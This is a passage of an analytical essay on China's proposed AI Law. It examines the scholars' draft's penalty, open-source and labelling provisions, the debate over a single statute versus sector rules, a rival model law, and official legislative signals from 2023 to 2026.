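Article 82 of the scholars' draft sets much heavier penalties than the April draft of the 2023 measures, which proposed fines of at most RMB 100,000. For an ordinary violation, regulators would order a correction, issue a warning and confiscate illegal income, and could fine a company up to RMB 1 million if it refused to comply. In serious cases, a department at provincial level or above could fine the company up to RMB 50 million or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover, suspend the business, and fine the managers responsible up to RMB 1 million each.

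For a company with a turnover of RMB 400 million, the maximum fine could be RMB 20 million (5 percent of turnover) or RMB 50 million (12.5 percent). The article does not specify whether the higher or lower limit applies, or whether the regulator may choose. The two limits are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion, and the gap between them widens above that. A company with a turnover of RMB 10 billion would face a maximum of either RMB 50 million or RMB 500 million. Article 83 requires regulators to consider a company's size and turnover, which may reduce the actual fine but does not settle which maximum applies.

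### Does the open-source exception have any work to do?

Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law. If the developer in the second version of the defamation case gave its model away, it would not be liable under Article 90, even without that article's exception. The exception matters only for a model that is open-source but not free, such as one whose developer publishes it but charges large companies for a licence. Article 94 does not define "free" or "open-source". Kazeeva finds the same phrase, "free and open-source", unclear in the rival proposal.

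In the symposium, Han limits the exclusion to the act of providing AI free and open-source, and Zhang writes that whoever builds on a foundation model, including an open-source one, bears the legal liability. Read literally, the exclusion could also let the app company argue that its product is outside the law because it runs on free and open-source AI. Han and Zhang's narrower reading is more sensible, since otherwise a company could escape the law by choosing a free model. But the exception at the end of Article 90 is still nearly redundant, because the article's opening rule already puts liability on the company that builds the app.

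A larger difficulty is that the exclusion has no limit on size or risk. A foundation model released free and open-source could meet every threshold for critical AI and still need no yearly assessment or safety report under Article 77. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies publish open models, so the exclusion could cover some of China's most capable systems. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that developers can already release a model on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, without a regulatory filing.

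Han's argument about control supports exempting developers from liability for what strangers do with a model after its release. It gives much less support for exempting them from safety tests before release, when they still have full control and can decide not to publish the model.

### Zhang's three layers in a joint text

The scholars' draft follows several ideas in the 2023 article, but seven people wrote it, and it does not identify who proposed which clause. Zhang wanted the law to treat foundation models as infrastructure and promote their development. The 18 articles of Chapter II do much of this by supporting shared computing power, public data, new foundation models and open-source projects. But the draft also places the largest foundation models under the strictest supervision.

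Zhang had proposed graded supervision and safe harbours for specialised models. The draft includes both, in different provisions, but has no separate regime for specialised models. Article 61 grades AI of every kind, and the safe harbour protects service providers. The draft divides duties among developers, providers and users, so a medical software firm that adapts a foundation model would be a developer and, if it sells the result, also a provider. These roles avoid the Interim Measures' awkward label of "content producer", but they describe what a company does rather than the layer in which it works.

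Zhang's tolerance for error in services reappears in two articles of the draft. Article 66 lets companies join supervised trials with some relief from liability, and Article 93 provides for reduced penalties. The draft also lets regulators revise its grades as technology changes, which fits Zhang's call for agile governance.

Chapter VI is harder to reconcile with the 2023 article, in which Zhang wanted to move beyond rules for single scenarios. The chapter has separate articles for nine uses or kinds of AI, including courts, news, medicine, social media bots and self-driving cars. Zheng defends it in the symposium, arguing that different uses raise different legal problems, such as accidents for cars, data protection for face recognition and copyright for generative AI. General provisions could then guide later laws for each industry. Article 72, for example, allows medical AI only as a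 reference for medical decisions. This rule would apply to the hospital chatbot whichever layer the mistake came from.

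## The case for an AI Law and what has become of it

In the year of the scholars' draft, Zhang also explained the reasoning for a national AI law in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang, 2024), "What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?", an article in the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. In the abstract, Zhang describes AI as a field in which countries compete over rules as well as technology. Zhang therefore argues that China's law should aim to promote development, put people first, suit the country's present stage and improve step by step. Zhang also wants the drafters to draw lessons from China's regulation of the internet and borrow from foreign and international rules where they fit.

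Zhang's most distinctive recommendation is that the law take the form of "general provisions" (总则式). In a Chinese code, the 总则 is the opening part, whose principles and definitions apply to everything after it. An AI Law of this kind might require every provider to assess risks before launch, but let transport officials decide how many kilometres a self-driving car must cover in tests. Leaving such details to agencies suits Zhang's concern with uncertainty, because an agency can rewrite its rules within months, while a statute normally needs three readings.

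In the Beihang symposium that Yang, Zhang and colleagues published in May 2024, Zhang calls China a "leading catcher-up" (领先的追赶者) in AI and concludes that the law should lighten providers' duties and leave them room for error. Zhang also endorses the slogan from the 2023 Caijing headline, repeating in the text that not developing is the greatest insecurity. The slogan was already in official use before the Caijing piece, since Zhang's footnote cites a People's Daily report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders in June 2023.

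In the same piece, Zhang insists that innovation should never come at the expense of individual rights. The two can conflict, since lifting a duty from a provider often removes a protection for some users. Zhang puts ethics first among the law's principles, ahead of innovation, but that principle is too general to settle questions such as how long a bank may take to explain an automated loan refusal.

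Zhang relies on emergency planning for risks that nobody foresees. Regulators would rank AI incidents by harm and reach, write response plans and rehearse them. This part of the argument is easier to defend than any fixed list of dangerous uses because it does not depend on predicting where the technology will go.

### One statute, or sector rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, made the opposing case in Legal Daily in July 2026, arguing that China should keep writing rules field by field and pass a single AI Law once conditions are ripe. Zhi says the "small, fast, smart" rules (小快灵) issued so far have dealt effectively with real problems, and that industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi also expects court cases and local experiments to give drafters material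 for a later national law.

The point about variety is the hardest for Zhang to answer. The right to a human decision in Article 35 of the scholars' draft helps someone refused a loan, but not a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who needs rules on brakes, road tests and insurance. Some evidence also supports learning from experiments. The paper *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* describes how autonomous driving and financial AI moved from local pilots to national standards.

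Zhi's timetable is weaker. Zhi says a comprehensive law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work, but gives no test for any of these. AI changes so quickly that a cautious official could say in any year that lawmakers don't yet understand how it develops.

Sector rules also rank below statutes, so the CAC cannot use them to create an exception to the Copyright Law for training data or rewrite the Civil Code's rules on who pays for an injury. Agencies therefore cannot close the gaps in the rules on training data, data ownership and liability alone. Zhi names all three among the priorities for the next three to five years, and calls the shortage of rules on data and other inputs the most serious constraint on the industry.

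That still does not make a single AI Law necessary, because the legislature could amend the older statutes one by one. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024), a paper on how China should position its AI legislation, recommends doing this in small, quick steps and warns that a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that would be hard to undo. The legislature has already tried this approach with a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which added an Article 20 on supporting AI innovation, ethics and security supervision, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, an overview from the law directory Legal 500. But Article 20 sets no detailed duties, so amending an existing law can produce empty principles too.

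A single statute would be better able to resolve overlapping requirements. In the symposium, Cheng Ying, one of Zhang's co-drafters, reports that companies struggle to tell where the assessment of a large model ends and the ethics review begins. Separate amendments could leave that confusion unresolved, since each would cover only part of a company's work.

Zheng Zhifeng, another co-drafter, comes closest to answering Zhi's worry about emptiness. Zheng argues in the symposium that even the Civil Code leaves many matters open, and that an AI Law should do so on purpose, with clauses that point to later legislation. But Zheng's example of a matter to leave open is property rights in data, where there is no consensus, and that is one of the gaps Zhi most wants filled.

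Zhang does not seem to have replied to Zhi directly. The closest thing to a reply is the China Daily article of April 2026, published about two months before Zhi's interview. In it, Zhang praises China's "small, fast and targeted" rules and suggests that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge. Zhang also describes these rules as part of a transition to a more comprehensive AI law of higher rank. Zhang's view of the order in which the rules and the law should come is therefore now close to Zhi's.

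Zhang's emphasis had changed by 2026. In 2023 Zhang wanted to replace rules written for one scenario after another, but the 2026 article lists a focus on applications among the strengths of the Chinese approach. Zhang also calls the Interim Measures "layered" because they mainly regulate services and leave room for models to develop, although they contain none of the separate regimes that Zhang had proposed. Zhang wrote the article for foreign readers of a state newspaper, where an author has reason to present the system at its best, so it may not mean that Zhang has dropped the earlier criticism.

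### Two rival drafts

The scholars' draft competes with another proposal. On 16 April 2024, a month after the draft's release, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Internet Society of China and several universities held a conference to present a second version of their own proposal, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). They had published the first version in August 2023, before Zhang's group published anything.

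The rival text, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), differs most clearly from Zhang's on licences. Zhou Hui, who works at the same institute as Zhi, explains in the symposium that the MAIL uses a negative list, and anyone who wants to develop or offer AI on that list needs a licence first. Outside the list, providers have to file with the regulator only once their service reaches a certain number of users, and those who only develop AI need not file at all.

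A company that wanted to build a system to control part of the power grid would need a licence under the Model Law before starting development, if the list includes such systems. Under the scholars' draft, it could build and launch the system after assessing the risks itself, and would register it only once regulators had identified it as critical AI. The draft requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation does (Article 49).

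Zhou says the Model Law's drafters avoided risk grades because unclear ones would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. This is a fair criticism of the adjustable grades in the scholars' draft. A company might find halfway through a two-year project that its product had moved into a stricter class. A published list is easier to plan around, but regulators would have to revise it too, and a company whose work was on it could not begin without permission. The case for requiring permission first is strong for a power grid, where a failure could cut off a city's electricity before regulators could act, but much weaker for a chatbot.

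Zhejiang University's law school and three legal research institutes released a further proposal in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) say the proposal responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These complaints have gained force since 2024. By mid-2026 the maker of an AI companion could face algorithm filing, a security assessment, labelling duties, an ethics review and new rules on human-like AI.

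The scholars' draft offers less on this point. It requires a risk assessment before launch, with no exception for small firms. The assessment must check whether an ethics review has taken place, but the draft does not merge the two processes. Cheng had asked in the symposium for simpler filing and fewer registration items for small companies, so at least one of Zhang's co-drafters saw the problem early.

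### The official record, 2023 to 2026

The government's legislative plan of June 2023, which Zheng quotes in the symposium, listed a draft AI Law among the bills that the State Council was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Akin Gump reported in April 2024 that the new plan called for submitting the draft that year. No official draft had come out by August 2026, according to Legal 500.

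Officials sounded less eager in 2025. Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a Beijing forum that AI needed regulation but that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou was also reluctant to copy the European Union AI Act's risk-based approach. That could be awkward for Zhang's group, whose draft also bases duties partly on possible harm, though the Interim Measures already commit the state to some kind of grading.

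The State Council's May 2025 plan did not raise the law's priority, as Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes a broader turn from a standalone statute towards "healthy development" of AI within existing law. But the idea survived in the legislature, which kept AI on its own work plan for 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* drew English-speaking readers' attention to a front-page report in Legal Daily that June about deputies who wanted an AI Law.

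The wording became firmer again on 11 May 2026, when the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on the healthy development of AI. The plan also called for faster work on separate laws and rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government was therefore following both Zhang's route of a single statute and Zhi's route of sector rules.

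The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It asked the bodies concerned to do the research and drafting promptly, with deliberation to follow "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). This commits the drafters to work but sets no date for the legislature to act. A month earlier, Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the Standing Committee's legislative office, had published an article on the subject. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) interpreted it as a sign of new priorities within a largely unchanged approach. Wang had based the article on a 2024 speech, so it is weak evidence of a fresh decision.

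Two statements from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, followed. After its press conference of 31 July 2026, the technology site IT之家 ran the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), or "NDRC: Will speed up the legislative process for the 'AI Law'". The article quotes the spokesperson only on domestic models and on monitoring risks. A monthly digest from the law firm 植德 (Merits & Tree) lists the same pledge, but without the spokesperson's exact words it is hard to know how firm the pledge was.

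The statement of 3 November is better documented. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's innovation and high-tech department, said China would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The basic legislation resembles Zhang's call for a general law built on earlier rules, while the laws on particular subjects are close to Zhi's programme. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI statute. Beijing News (新京报) reported on 2 November that Yang Xiangbin, a Ministry of Justice official speaking at a conference on international commercial law, had also called for progress on AI-related legislation.

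The cities of Hangzhou and Xiamen both opened draft regulations on their AI industries for comment in July 2026. The state magazine Liaowang, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), presents such local laws as trial runs for national rules on AI safety. Zhi wants to see this kind of experiment before a national law. It also gives the central government a reason to wait for results, which could take years.

### Whether Zhang's ideas reached binding rules: the case of labelling

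Labelling is a fairly clean test of the scholars' draft, because binding rules on the same subject followed it. Article 48 of the draft requires providers to put an invisible identifier in AI content and to maintain a way of tracing it. If the public might mistake the content for something else, the provider must also add a visible sign. Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or hide the identifier or the sign.

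The Measures for the Labelling of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard on the technical details. They combine visible labels with hidden ones, which providers place in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. Zhang explains in *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content*, a commentary on the measures, that the visible label shows which content is generated, while the hidden one shows who generated it and who is spreading it.

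The 2025 measures give duties to more parties than Article 48, which requires only the provider to label. If someone uses an app to make a video of a flooded railway station, the app must mark the video visibly and write its own details into the file's metadata. If the user posts the video, the user should declare that AI made it. The video platform must check the metadata and add a notice for viewers, and an app store must check the labelling materials when it reviews the app. Under Article 48, the platform would have no labelling duty unless it was also the provider.

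Zhang presents labelling as an international consensus, citing the United Nations, the United States, Singapore, the European Union and Britain. These examples show more agreement on the aim than on a legal duty to label. The American document was technical guidance, and the British bill had only had its first reading, which is a formality. Zhang also cites a Hong Kong fraud in which criminals used a faked video conference to take up to HK$200 million from a company. A labelling law might not have stopped them, since fraudsters can run a model on their own computers and leave out both labels. Labels work better against false content that ordinary users make with commercial apps and share carelessly.

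Zhang expects labelling to develop from checking whether a machine made something into judging whether the content is reliable enough, which would be much harder. A hidden label can record that an app produced a weather forecast, but someone still has to check whether the forecast was reliable.

Article 48 resembles the 2025 measures, but the resemblance is poor evidence that one led to the other. China had required labels since the deep synthesis rules of 2022, which required providers to mark content that might confuse the public and banned the removal of the marks. In April 2026 Zhang traced the labelling system to those rules, and the commentary on the 2025 measures does not mention the scholars' draft. Zhang had a chance to press the idea in consultations on AI rules, but the CAC could have reached the same design by extending its own earlier work. The main advance of the 2025 measures,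 the additional duties on platforms, app stores and users, has no counterpart in Article 48.
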